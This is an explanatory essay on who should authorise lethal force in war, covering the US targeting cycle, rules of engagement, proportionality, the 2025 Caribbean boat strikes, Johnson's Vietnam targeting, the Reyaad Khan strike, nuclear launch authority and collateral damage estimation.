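# Who should authorise lethal force in war: one senior official, an institution or an algorithm

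## What it means to authorise lethal force in war

Authorising lethal force in war means deciding that an armed force may attack a particular person, vehicle, building or piece of ground. Under military rules, that decision may fall to a president or minister, a commander in the field or, in an emergency, the soldier under fire. Software now does part of the work leading up to the decision, and some weapons can pick out and hit a target without a further human command.

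The *target engagement authority* is the commander or official who must approve an attack on a given target before a force carries it out. This formal approval is one of many decisions, made by many people, that lead to an attack, although the term suggests that one person decides at one moment. The United States has published much of its targeting procedure, so an American strike is a convenient example.

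### One strike, step by step

Suppose a drone crew sees a truck with a rocket launcher pull into a shed between houses at the edge of a town. Nobody had planned to attack the shed that day. US forces would handle it in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the US services, lists these steps.

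The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, makes some of the choices before the truck appears by telling the staff which kinds of target matter most, how much risk to accept and which subordinates may approve what. If launchers were a low priority, the crew might note the truck and fly on.

In the find step, analysts decide whether what they see on the screen deserves more attention. They can pursue it at once, pass it to planners to deal with later, keep watching, or drop it. They can also add it to the no-strike list, which holds places such as hospitals and schools that law or orders protect. Fixing the target means confirming what it is, exactly where it is and how long it will probably stay. Tracking means keeping it in view. If the truck leaves and the drone loses it, the staff have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

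Most of the deliberation happens in the step called "target". Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and they choose a weapon. Trained and certified specialists use a set method to produce a *collateral damage estimate*, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike may cause. In this case, they estimate what a given bomb would probably do to the people in the houses next door. A military lawyer advises, and then someone approves or refuses the attack. The approval is one of seven things the Joint Chiefs say this step should produce, along with the damage estimate and the clearing of friendly forces from the area.

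A low estimate of expected harm does not oblige a commander to strike, because the Joint Chiefs rule out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". When the staff expect harm above the limit for that theatre of war, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

In the engage step, the crew receive the order and keep checking the target's identity until they fire. Afterwards, analysts assess what the weapon hit and whether to attack again.

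One officer approved the strike on the shed, but the decision also depended on an analyst, who had identified the shape under the tarpaulin as a launcher, and a specialist, who had estimated how many people were likely to be next door. If either was wrong, even a conscientious officer would have passed the mistake on.

### Planned attacks and targets of opportunity

The shed was a case of *dynamic targeting*, in which a force finds a target during operations and decides whether to attack it within minutes or hours. In *deliberate targeting*, staff plan and review attacks in advance. The distinction depends on time, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against the common assumption that it depends on whether the target moves, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too.

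Deliberate targeting runs through a longer cycle of six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance.
2. Staff develop, check and rank possible targets.
3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list, and planners assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
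6. Analysts assess the results, which feed the next round.

According to the U.S. Air Force, most parts of a joint force work on a planning cycle of about 72 to 96 hours, and an air headquarters usually has five daily orders in progress at once, at different stages. The commander's approval in phase four therefore covers a whole list of targets. Each target has been vetted individually, but nobody at the top has to be thinking about a particular target when it is attacked.

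An air strike can involve more than one authorisation. After the joint force commander approves the planned missions, the air component commander passes engagement authority to the crews who fly them. The pilot then formally holds that authority, within the mission's orders. In dynamic targeting, the authority often stays in the operations centre or with a controller on the ground or in another aircraft, and whoever holds it must clear the crew to attack.

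Dynamic and planned strikes have opposite weaknesses. A dynamic strike usually has an identifiable approver but little time for scrutiny. The same general standards of intelligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about the target than in a planned attack. The Air Force adds that details such as fuse settings and the direction of approach may get less thought, which can increase collateral damage. A planned strike gets days of scrutiny, but so many people are involved that it is harder to say who made the decision.

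### Rules of engagement and self-defence

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and on whose approval a force may use weapons. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a 2020 handbook for US military lawyers, lists three purposes for them. The policy purpose is to serve the government's aims, which may mean ruling out some targets or weapons to avoid escalation or keep foreign opinion favourable. The operational purpose is to fit the use of force to the mission, for instance by allowing a unit on a training exercise to use force only in self-defence. The legal purpose is to keep commanders within the law, and the rules may be stricter than the law.

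In the United States, these orders start as standing rules for all forces abroad. Each regional command adapts the rules, and each lower headquarters can adapt them again, through as many as nine levels, until a soldier receives a pocket-sized card. According to Joint Staff J7's training paper *Authorities* (2016), approved rules set out what force a unit may use in a situation, but commanders and operators decide whether to use it.

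Politicians and commentators disagree about how tight the rules of engagement should be. Pete Hegseth, as US defense secretary, told an assembly of generals and admirals in autumn 2025 that the country would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement", and promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". Behind this is a serious worry that a soldier who has to ask first may lose the target or die waiting. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* answers that the rules carry national strategy and legal duties down to the platoon, and that a junior officer sees only the last and shortest version of them. The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of restriction. A government can loosen those it added for policy reasons, but not those that restate the law.

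Self-defence works differently. Under the American standing rules of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in part under freedom of information law, a unit commander always keeps the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a *hostile act*, meaning an attack, or *hostile intent*, meaning the threat of imminent force. Individual soldiers may also fire in self-defence without asking permission, unless their unit commander has restricted that right, although people often describe it as absolute.

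The permission is broad because "imminent" need not mean immediate, and anyone at any level may judge that a threat is imminent. A patrol that sees men aiming a mortar at it does not have to wait for the first round. Unit self-defence also extends to other US forces nearby. If the launcher in the shed were rolled out and aimed at an American base down the road, the drone crew might have grounds to fire at once, without going through the process described in the last few pages. *Rules of Engagement* acknowledges that the line between defending a unit and carrying out its mission is not always clear.

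Case-by-case findings are also unnecessary once the proper authority declares an enemy force hostile. US units may then attack its members because they belong to it, whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. This single high-level decision means soldiers don't have to judge at every encounter whether a person's conduct justifies an attack.

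### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three legal duties apply whoever decides. *Distinction* requires a force to direct its attacks only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* are the practical steps that allow a force to meet the other two duties.

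The main treaty text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to refrain from attacks that would break the proportionality rule. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. The attacker must also warn civilians where circumstances allow.

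A speaker at a roundtable published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) explained that a commander can judge proportionality only after taking precautions, because the precautions determine how much harm to expect. Using a smaller bomb on the shed, or striking when the neighbours are out, changes the expected harm that the commander has to weigh.

The same speaker said the duty lasts up to the attack, and sometimes through it, and falls on whoever has both the authority and the practical ability to act. Approval from headquarters therefore does not relieve the crew of the duty. If children run into the yard, the people watching the screen must reconsider the attack. Some states have tried to narrow the duty. Switzerland once declared that the duties bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but later withdrew the declaration. Other states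 have defined "feasible". Algeria, in a declaration held in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database, interpreted it as what the circumstances, information and means available at the time allow.

Article 57 refers to deciders in the plural. Its drafters assumed that they would be people, but the article does not require a single person to decide, or a senior one. Governments have not agreed on whether it requires people at all. On one reading it does, because it uses the verbs "plan" and "decide", and only people do either. On another, it prescribes an analysis, and a machine that performed the analysis as well as a staff officer would satisfy it.

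Several of the states that fight most often never joined the treaty. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. These states are instead bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist as custom, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of custom for the duty of precautions, and Just Security reports that the United States treats Article 57 as custom. The definition of proportionality that Joint Staff J7 teaches to American commanders is close to the Protocol's own. A state outside the treaty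 has more room to argue about wording, but it still has the three duties.

### Three answers

The authority to approve lethal force could rest with a named senior official, a shared institutional process or an algorithm. The best argument for the official is that a person who must approve a strike, and whom everybody can identify afterwards, has the strongest reason to examine it carefully first. In an institutional process, commanders, analysts and lawyers decide at different levels under common rules. Its advocates can say that no official knows enough about the weapon, the law, the target and the target's neighbours to judge well alone, or can stay awake for every strike. The argument for an algorithm is that software can apply the same test to every target, faster than any staff and without fear, fatigue or anger.

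Real systems combine individual officials, institutions and algorithms. The secretary of defense or the president would decide whether to strike the shed if the expected harm were high enough, and an officer in the operations centre would decide if it were not. Whoever decided would rely on staff, who would use models to predict the weapon's effect from the target's size and hardness and the weapon's altitude and angle.

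An algorithm can take on more of the decision in two ways. A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the approval to a person. An *autonomous weapon system*, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In both cases, it is unclear who answers for a mistake. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but software is not a subordinate in that sense.

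### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about automation use three terms to describe a person's control over an attack. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack, as when software flags a launcher as a target and waits for approval. A human is *on the loop* when the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, as when a ship's gun fires on incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to switch it off. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody intervenes between activation and attack, as with a munition that circles an area searching for enemy radar signals and has no link back to its crew.

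The "loop" shorthand is useful, but it describes only the last step in authorising an attack. People choose where a radar-hunting munition flies, for how long and what signals it seeks, and those choices may do more to protect civilians than a hurried final approval. A person in the loop may see only a set of coordinates before approving an attack. A supervisor on the loop can intervene, but that power is of little use if the attack is over before they have read the screen.

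The three labels also do not correspond exactly to "autonomous weapons", the term that governments argue about most. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that there is no agreement on what the term means. Two governments can therefore both promise to restrict autonomous weapons when only one of them counts the ship's gun as such a weapon.

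## Reserving the decision to one senior official

A government can reserve the decision to attack for one person, such as a president, a minister or a senior commander. Pete Hegseth reserved that decision for himself in September 2025, for the first American attacks on boats that his government said were smuggling drugs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth cites ‘fog of war’ in defending follow-on strike* (2025) reports that he recalled saying, "I'm going to be the one to make the call," and that he said any leader would want to "own that responsibility".

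### Why one person should decide

Sole responsibility is useful in practice because an official who cannot share the blame with a committee has good reason to ask awkward questions before approving a strike.

Reserving the decision to a senior official also has a democratic justification. Unlike generals, presidents stand for election, and ministers answer to legislatures that can question them, cut off their funding or remove them. When an attack would open a new campaign or risk bringing another country into the war, voters can reasonably expect the people they elected to decide. Hegseth gave a version of this argument in December 2025, according to the transcript in the Reagan Foundation's *Keynote Discussion*. He said that a defense secretary should make few military decisions and leave most to local commanders, but that he had kept decisions on the first few boat strikes at his own level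 because of their "strategic implications".

Advocates also expect this arrangement to encourage restraint. A politician who authorises a strike that ends in disaster loses reputation and perhaps office, and staff who must take each request to the top will probably not submit marginal ones.

How much restraint this produces depends on the official's political incentives. An official who fears looking weak has a reason not to refuse a strike, and a strike that kills people whom nobody at home will count may do the official no political harm. President Trump announced the first boat strike by posting a video of it on social media, which suggests that his administration expected credit for it.

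### Why one person is not enough

The most obvious difficulty is time. Hegseth said that his briefing before the first strike lasted 20 or 30 minutes. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) counts more than 65 such US attacks in the following year. At half an hour each, the briefings would have taken the secretary a manageable 33 hours or so over the year. In an air war with 100 targets a day, briefings of only 20 minutes would take 33 hours every day. One official can therefore decide on each strike in a small campaign, but in a large one must either decide on only a few targets personally or approve lists without examining them.

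The official's distance from the strike is harder to fix. The official is usually in a capital, watching a video feed or listening to a summary. Hegseth watched the first boat strike live but said he saw no survivors because, with the fire and smoke, "you can't see anything".

The official also depends on the briefing. Hegseth said that lawyers and intelligence analysts took part, and that a "red team", a group assigned to attack the case for a strike, tested every aspect of it. His own task was to say "Execute or don't execute". He could ask questions, but he could hardly check for himself who was on a speedboat in the Caribbean.

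Finally, the official can order a strike without anyone else's agreement, whereas the United States has used a process for some counterterrorism strikes in which seven approvers had to agree. Subordinates can advise against an attack, and American forces must refuse a clearly illegal order. But that duty does little to guard against ordinary bad judgment, because a foolish strike can be lawful, and a junior officer who refuses to carry one out risks their career if they turn out to be wrong.

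### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

The attack opened a campaign that was still under way on 30 November 2026, when a strike killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). The Trump administration holds that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the boats' crews are combatants, but a broad range of legal experts reject this, according to *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors* (Savage, Barnes and colleagues, New York Times, December 2025). If the experts are right, these were killings of criminal suspects outside any war, and the approver's seniority made no difference to their legality. The first strike is still a useful case because so much has come out about who decided what.

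Before the attack, Hegseth met special operations commanders and briefed them on a written *execute order*, a military order to carry out an operation. Two officials who supported the campaign described the meeting to Savage and colleagues. The order was to engage the boat with lethal force. Five officials said Hegseth had directed a strike that would kill the people aboard and destroy the boat and its supposed cargo of drugs, but had not specifically addressed what should happen if the first missile failed to do all of this.

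The best-known dispute in the case is whether Hegseth said anything beyond the written order. The Washington Post reported that he gave a spoken order to kill the entire crew, and that the commander ordered a second strike to comply. Hegseth called the report "fabricated". The two officials who described the meeting to the New York Times said he gave no verbal instruction at the meeting beyond the written order. The commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, told lawmakers in a closed briefing that there had been no "kill them all" order, according to Local 10's *Navy admiral says Hegseth didn’t issue ‘kill’ order before secondary attack* (2025). Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat who attended the briefing, summarised the order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat".

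In all these versions, Hegseth ordered an attack meant to kill the crew, so they are closer than the denials suggest. They differ over whether he also wanted survivors killed if they could no longer fight. The Pentagon's own law of war manual prohibits fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors, so an order to kill them would be unlawful in any war.

Accounts of the planning for survivors also conflict. Raw Story's *Explosive report reveals Hegseth's pre-approved order ahead of strike on boat survivors* relays a later New York Times report that Hegseth had approved contingency plans before the campaign began. The military would try to rescue people who seemed helpless and shipwrecked, but would attack again if they did something hostile, such as contacting other cartel members. Hegseth has said that a protocol existed. But Latin Times, also relaying the New York Times, describes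 an order signed by Trump that had gaps in its plans for survivors and that military lawyers later revised. Both accounts could be true if the plans for survivors were in a separate document, but nobody outside the government can tell without the papers.

On the day, Bradley was at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where he and other officers watched live video of a speedboat with 11 men aboard. Hegseth heard the briefing and approved the strike. Bradley consulted his senior legal adviser, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, and then ordered a Navy SEAL unit to fire. So even though the defense secretary had reserved this strike for himself, an officer below him also gave an order. Hegseth says he stayed for perhaps five minutes after the missile hit and then left, because from then on it was a "tactical operation", and a secretary "shouldn't be fighting tactics".

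Two survivors climbed onto the overturned hull and drifted for about 45 minutes while an American aircraft filmed them. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reports that they waved their arms, which five people familiar with Bradley's briefings took as a signal for help, rescue or surrender. An official who knew Bradley's thinking said the admiral had not seen it as a "two-arm surrender". Vazquez and Robertson, in *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say*, report that lawmakers who watched the video told the Washington Post the pair were trying to flip the boat when the next missile struck.

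Bradley consulted Hamaguchi again before ordering that missile. A lawmaker told Turse that Bradley had said Hamaguchi judged another strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected. The Washington Post reported that it was unclear whether she had actively supported the strike. The missile killed both men, and two more missiles sank the wreck.

The law of war protects shipwrecked people, meaning those in peril at sea who are not committing any hostile act. The Pentagon manual uses an order to fire on them as its example of a clearly illegal order. Bradley told lawmakers that the two men did not qualify as shipwrecked. He argued that the drugs might have survived the first blast and that the men might have radioed for help or floated to meet another boat.

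Conflicting reports about a radio weaken this account. One official told the New York Times that the military had intercepted a call from a survivor. But Bradley told lawmakers that the men did not appear to have any device to call with, according to a CNN report relayed by Newswav. Hegseth still mentioned "access to radios" when he defended the strike after that briefing.

### Whose decision was it?

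The White House attributed the second strike to Bradley. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Hegseth had authorised the admiral "to conduct these kinetic strikes" and that Bradley had acted within his authority. Trump said he would not have wanted a second strike. Hegseth said that he had learned of the strike a couple of hours later, and that Bradley had "complete authority" to order it and was right to do so. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, described these statements as an attempt to shift the blame.

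According to officials, Hegseth decided that this boat was a legitimate target, that the force should attack it, and that the attack should be lethal. He left Bradley to decide how many missiles to use, when the job was finished, and whether the force could lawfully kill anyone still alive.

It makes sense for a minister to leave the number of missiles to the commander, who shouldn't have to telephone Washington because a weapon missed. But the decision to attack the two men on the hull was different, because the facts in Hegseth's briefing no longer held. He had approved an attack on a moving speedboat with 11 people in it, and Bradley was now looking at a capsized hull with two. There also seems to have been time to ask Hegseth again, since the 45 minutes between the first two missiles was longer than the briefing on which he had based his approval.

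Hegseth had kept the first decision for himself because of its strategic implications, but this did not guarantee that he would control the most important one. The choice with the largest political consequences led to two congressional inquiries and accusations of a war crime, and he says he did not know anyone was making it.

He did not keep the authority for long. By December 2025 he was saying of the later strikes that "The decision's not at my level anymore". In November 2026 he still told reporters that the campaign and other operations had been "ordered by the commander-in-chief, then ordered by myself" (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*). An official can take responsibility for a campaign in this sense without having judged most of the attacks in it.

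### What the inquiries have found

The inquiries have established little in public. The Daily Herald's *GOP signals end to probes into military’s killing of boat strike survivors* reports that the Republican chairs of the Senate and House armed services committees opened investigations in late 2025 and signalled an end to them within weeks. Senator Roger Wicker said he had seen "no evidence of war crimes", and Representative Mike Rogers said the operation had followed a lawful process. Wicker added that the country should support service members who act on the advice of senior lawyers. That principle is fair, but the Pentagon had not given Congress the written opinion of Bradley's lawyer.

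Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said that the Pentagon had briefed the committee for months without mentioning that anyone survived the first missile. Senators learned about the survivors from the press. The Pentagon had not handed over Hegseth's orders either. *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump’s Boat Strike Campaign* lists what was missing, including the execute orders, unedited video of every strike, and the recordings and chat logs from 2 September.

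In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, began examining whether the forces involved had followed the six-phase targeting cycle. The Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reports that the office started the review on its own initiative and would not say when it would finish. The office appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. A staff can follow all six phases and still attack someone it should not.

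A Pentagon report on civilian casualties concluded that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) quotes officials who called this "sickening" and a "joke". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the civilian total excludes anyone the government counts as a combatant.

Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth in November 2026, one of which accuses him of extrajudicial killings. The House voted 211 to 204 to send them to a committee instead of voting on them directly (*Pete Hegseth Cites Trump's Orders in Defense Against His Impeachment Effort*, The Intellectualist, 2026). Smith, who is about to take over the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to call in the people who made decisions about the strikes (*'Ugly fight' looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth's deadly secret*, Raw Story,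 2026). Having a named decider has given Congress someone to pursue, but after 15 months the public still has not seen the order.

### Johnson's bombing targets

President Lyndon Johnson tried to decide far more himself. From March 1965 to November 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. Johnson and a few advisers reviewed the proposed targets, often over Tuesday lunch at the White House. In the early months officials in Washington also set the timing of raids and the number of aircraft. The secretaries of state and defense regularly attended the lunches, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, did not do so until late 1967.

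In 1964 the Joint Chiefs drew up a list of 94 targets in North Vietnam, which they wanted to hit hard and fast. President Johnson released them a few at a time and restricted bombing around Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and the Chinese border. He mainly feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea in 1950. No pilot or air commander was in a position to make that judgment about the whole conflict, and this is the best argument for having a political leader decide. Johnson's limits may have helped to keep China out of the ground war in the South, though it did send engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam.

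Reserving strike decisions to President Johnson made them slow and sometimes badly informed. In the spring of 1965, American reconnaissance photographed sites being built near Hanoi for Soviet surface-to-air missiles. Officials in Washington held back from attacking the sites, partly because some doubted that the North Vietnamese would use the missiles and partly because Soviet technicians might be there. Johnson permitted a raid on the sites only after a missile brought down an American fighter in July.

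A Senate subcommittee concluded in 1967 that civilians had wrongly overruled professional military advice. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had told it that bombing could not win the Vietnam War whichever targets President Johnson approved. If McNamara was right, Johnson's critics were blaming the way he approved targets for the failure of a policy that would have failed anyway.

Johnson also had less control over the campaign than his reputation suggests. Most sorties were "armed reconnaissance", in which pilots flew along roads and railways within set areas and attacked the traffic they found. Like Hegseth, Johnson controlled only the choices he had recognised as decisions, such as which power stations and bridges to bomb, while pilots in their twenties and thirties chose which trucks to attack.

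### The strike on Reyaad Khan

The British government came closer to reserving the whole decision about a single killing to one senior official. On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. Seventeen days later the prime minister, David Cameron, told the House of Commons that senior ministers on the National Security Council had agreed that the military should act if the opportunity arose. He said the attorney general had advised that there was a legal basis, and the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, had authorised the operation.

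This strike had much of what advocates of a named decision-maker want. It targeted a particular man, ministers took legal advice beforehand, and the prime minister defended it in Parliament. Cameron justified it as self-defence, saying Khan had been helping to plan attacks in Britain. The strike killed two other Islamic State fighters, one of them also British.

The decision was controversial because the Commons had approved British strikes against Islamic State in Iraq but not in Syria. In a 2016 report, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted that the government might sometimes have to kill to protect life, but pressed ministers to set out the legal basis for doing so outside a recognised armed conflict. The government was reluctant to discuss what it called hypothetical cases.

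Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, examined the intelligence and reported in 2017 that it had no doubt Khan posed a very serious threat. The committee wanted to know how ministers had weighed that threat, but the government refused to hand over the papers officials had given them. The committee told Parliament that without those papers it could not be sure it had established the full facts about the authorisation.

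A defender of the government could reply that ministers need frank advice in private, and that the committee had seen enough to confirm that the danger was real. But if one official is named as the decider so that others can judge the decision, they need to know what that official knew. In both Britain and the United States, legislators could identify the official who had approved the attack but could not read what that official had read.

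### Nuclear launch

In the extreme form of this arrangement, the American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody else has to agree, and the harm could be almost unlimited. If Russia launched an intercontinental missile, it would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine would take much less. After the military had detected the launch and briefed the president, perhaps ten minutes would remain to decide.

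The president would normally confer with military and civilian advisers, but need not follow their advice or even seek it. An aide who stays nearby carries a briefcase with the prepared attack options. To give the order, the president reads out a code that confirms his or her identity, and officers at the Pentagon or a backup command post send the launch message to the crews. At least two officers in a missile launch centre must act together to fire, and every other level except the president's has a similar rule.

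The practice began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. Until then, commanders could use further bombs as they became ready. Truman wanted a civilian to make the choice, and in later years he kept that choice from generals who saw the bomb as just another weapon.

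The case for a second official starts from the risk that the president is drunk, deluded, misinformed or reckless. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer in 1973, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from missile duty and later discharged him. Misinformation is at least as serious a worry. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded an exercise tape into a live system. Officers found the mistake within minutes, but a president who believed the screens could have retaliated for an attack that had not happened.

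In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, scholars of security and law, proposed requiring the secretary of defense to certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first is genuine, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey would go further and forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

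Opponents reply that deterrence depends on an enemy being certain of retaliation. If two people had to agree, an enemy could try to kill or cut off either of them, or gamble that they would disagree. Some add that Congress cannot give a subordinate a veto because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. A practical objection is that the president appoints the secretary of defense and can dismiss whoever holds the post, so the second approval might come from someone chosen for their willingness to give it.

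The argument from speed is strong when missiles are already on their way, but much weaker for a first strike, when the president chooses the moment and could usually spend an hour consulting a second official. For that reason, most proposals for a check cover only first use. A pre-emptive strike on an enemy who seems about to launch falls between these cases and is harder to judge, and it is also where bad intelligence would do the most damage. Having to dismiss a defense secretary before starting a nuclear war would at least delay the president and alert other people, though a compliant secretary would be no check.

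### What the order has to state

A senior official's approval of an order is meaningful only if people who read the order later can tell which killings the official approved. The order therefore has to identify the target closely enough to exclude others, and to state what the force is attacking. Hegseth's order reportedly covered the crew, the boat and the drugs together, so officials could defend the second strike as an attack on the wreck and its cargo that killed the two men incidentally. Geoffrey Corn, formerly the US Army's senior adviser on the law of war, told Savage and colleagues that an order specifically to finish off shipwrecked survivors would be unambiguously criminal, but that an order to finish destroying a vessel with people clinging to it would be more complicated. He suggested that investigators find out whether the missile was designed to kill people or to break up large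 objects. A precise order would have made the intention easier to establish.

The order also needs to set limits, including the area, the kinds of weapon, the civilian harm that the official has accepted, and what the force must do about people who surrender, are wounded or end up in the water. Firing a missile at a boat with 11 people in it can foreseeably leave survivors, so the drafters could have covered them in the order instead of leaving the subject to a conversation at Fort Bragg.

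Approval should also expire. Ministers who approve an attack "if the opportunity arises", as in Khan's case, are relying on intelligence that gets older every day. A time limit requires someone to review that intelligence. Approval can also end with a specific event, so that permission to hit a boat at sea lapses when the boat reaches harbour or takes on passengers.

The hardest part to draft is the list of changes that require fresh approval. If it is too long, the official ends up directing tactics from a distance, as Johnson sometimes did, and if it is too short, other people make decisions for which the official is responsible. A reasonable test is whether the change would have altered the original briefing. Firing another missile at a boat that is still under way would not need fresh approval, but a capsized boat, a new group of people or a different target would. When the official cannot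 be reached, the force should hold its fire unless it has to defend itself. Stopping an attack should never need permission, because anyone able to call off an unlawful attack already has a duty to do so.

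## Delegating the decision by thresholds in the rules of engagement

A senior commander in a large air war cannot examine every strike, but can use the rules of engagement to decide in advance which strikes subordinates may approve. The rules might let a colonel approve an attack on a mortar crew in open country, while a general decides on any strike likely to kill civilians.

### How authority moves down

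Commanders can delegate by type of target. During the war against Islamic State, US forces repeatedly bombed the trucks that carried the group's oil. Colonel Steve Warren, the US military's spokesman in Baghdad, used the trucks as an example in Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). He explained that once a higher headquarters has seen enough requests of the same kind, it may tell its subordinates to stop sending them up for approval.

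Permission can also depend on place and time. Officials quoted in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) described permissions that covered an area as small as a city block and lasted a matter of hours. Commanders also delegate urgent decisions to lower ranks, because a militant leader driving along an open road may be gone before a distant headquarters replies. In self-defence, the most urgent case, troops don't need to ask permission.

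The most elaborate rules concern expected civilian harm. Warren said some strikes needed a more senior approver than others because of "how many civilians we believe are potentially at risk." An order can combine several of these tests.

### The collateral damage estimate, level by level

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American method for estimating civilian harm as it stood in the middle of the campaign against the Islamic State. The Pentagon has since revised it, and a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 version. Analysts qualify to use the method in a five-day course.

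The analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the process stops. The analyst then marks out a danger area around the target and checks it for houses, schools, people and anything else the attack should not harm. If the area is clear, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. If not, the analyst goes on to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon allow a smaller danger area.

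1. **Level 1** uses a radius that covers almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. The analyst also checks whether the target has a civilian use, whether the enemy is holding human shields there, and whether an attack could release poisonous chemicals or cause a flood.
2. **Level 2** assumes a precision-guided weapon but leaves open which one.
3. **Level 3** uses the radius for a particular warhead and fuse. At the first three levels, the limit is a 10% chance of serious injury to someone standing unprotected in the open.
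4. **Level 4** takes account of how strongly the nearby buildings are built. A guided bomb must explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments, and the limit is 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings. The method assumes here that civilians are indoors.
5. **Level 5** is for attacks that the earlier levels could not clear. The analyst now estimates how many civilians the strike will kill or injure.

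Training slides by Van Hoofstat (2018) show the area's radius shrinking from 500 metres at level 1 to 200, 100 and 20 metres at levels 2, 3 and 4. Targets with a civilian use go to level 5 whatever the distances, as do attacks that endanger known human shields or people gathered outdoors.

The level 5 calculation is simple:

*casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

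For a guided bomb with a delayed fuse, the casualty factor for people indoors is 1 if any part of their building lies in the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half. Suppose a house next to the target has 2,400 square feet of floor, half of it inside the radius, and the staff's tables assume five people per 1,000 square feet at night. That puts six people inside the radius. The estimate is six casualties if the house reaches into the inner half, and otherwise 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to two.

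Analysts estimate casualties separately for day, night and special occasions such as a religious festival. In one of Van Hoofstat's examples, an attack on a headquarters would cause an estimated 250 casualties by day and 12 at night, so the staff restrict it to night.

The staff then compare the estimate with the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian casualties above which the decision must go to a higher authority. The president or the defense secretary could set this figure for each operation, and regional commanders could set it if neither did. Under the 2015 rules, a strike counted as over the cut-off only if its estimate exceeded the figure at every available time. The defense secretary or the president could delegate even those decisions. An estimate at or below the cut-off counted as "low", so with a cut-off of 12, an attack expected to kill or injure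 12 civilians would be a low-estimate strike.

The cut-off has varied widely. A retired officer told Military Times that it was as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, and nine in Afghanistan in 2010. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a coalition strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that broke a limit of zero. The cut-off determines who can authorise a strike, but the law of proportionality applies whether the expected harm is above or below it. Depending on how much the target matters, a strike expected to harm 30 civilians can be legal and one expected to harm three can be illegal.

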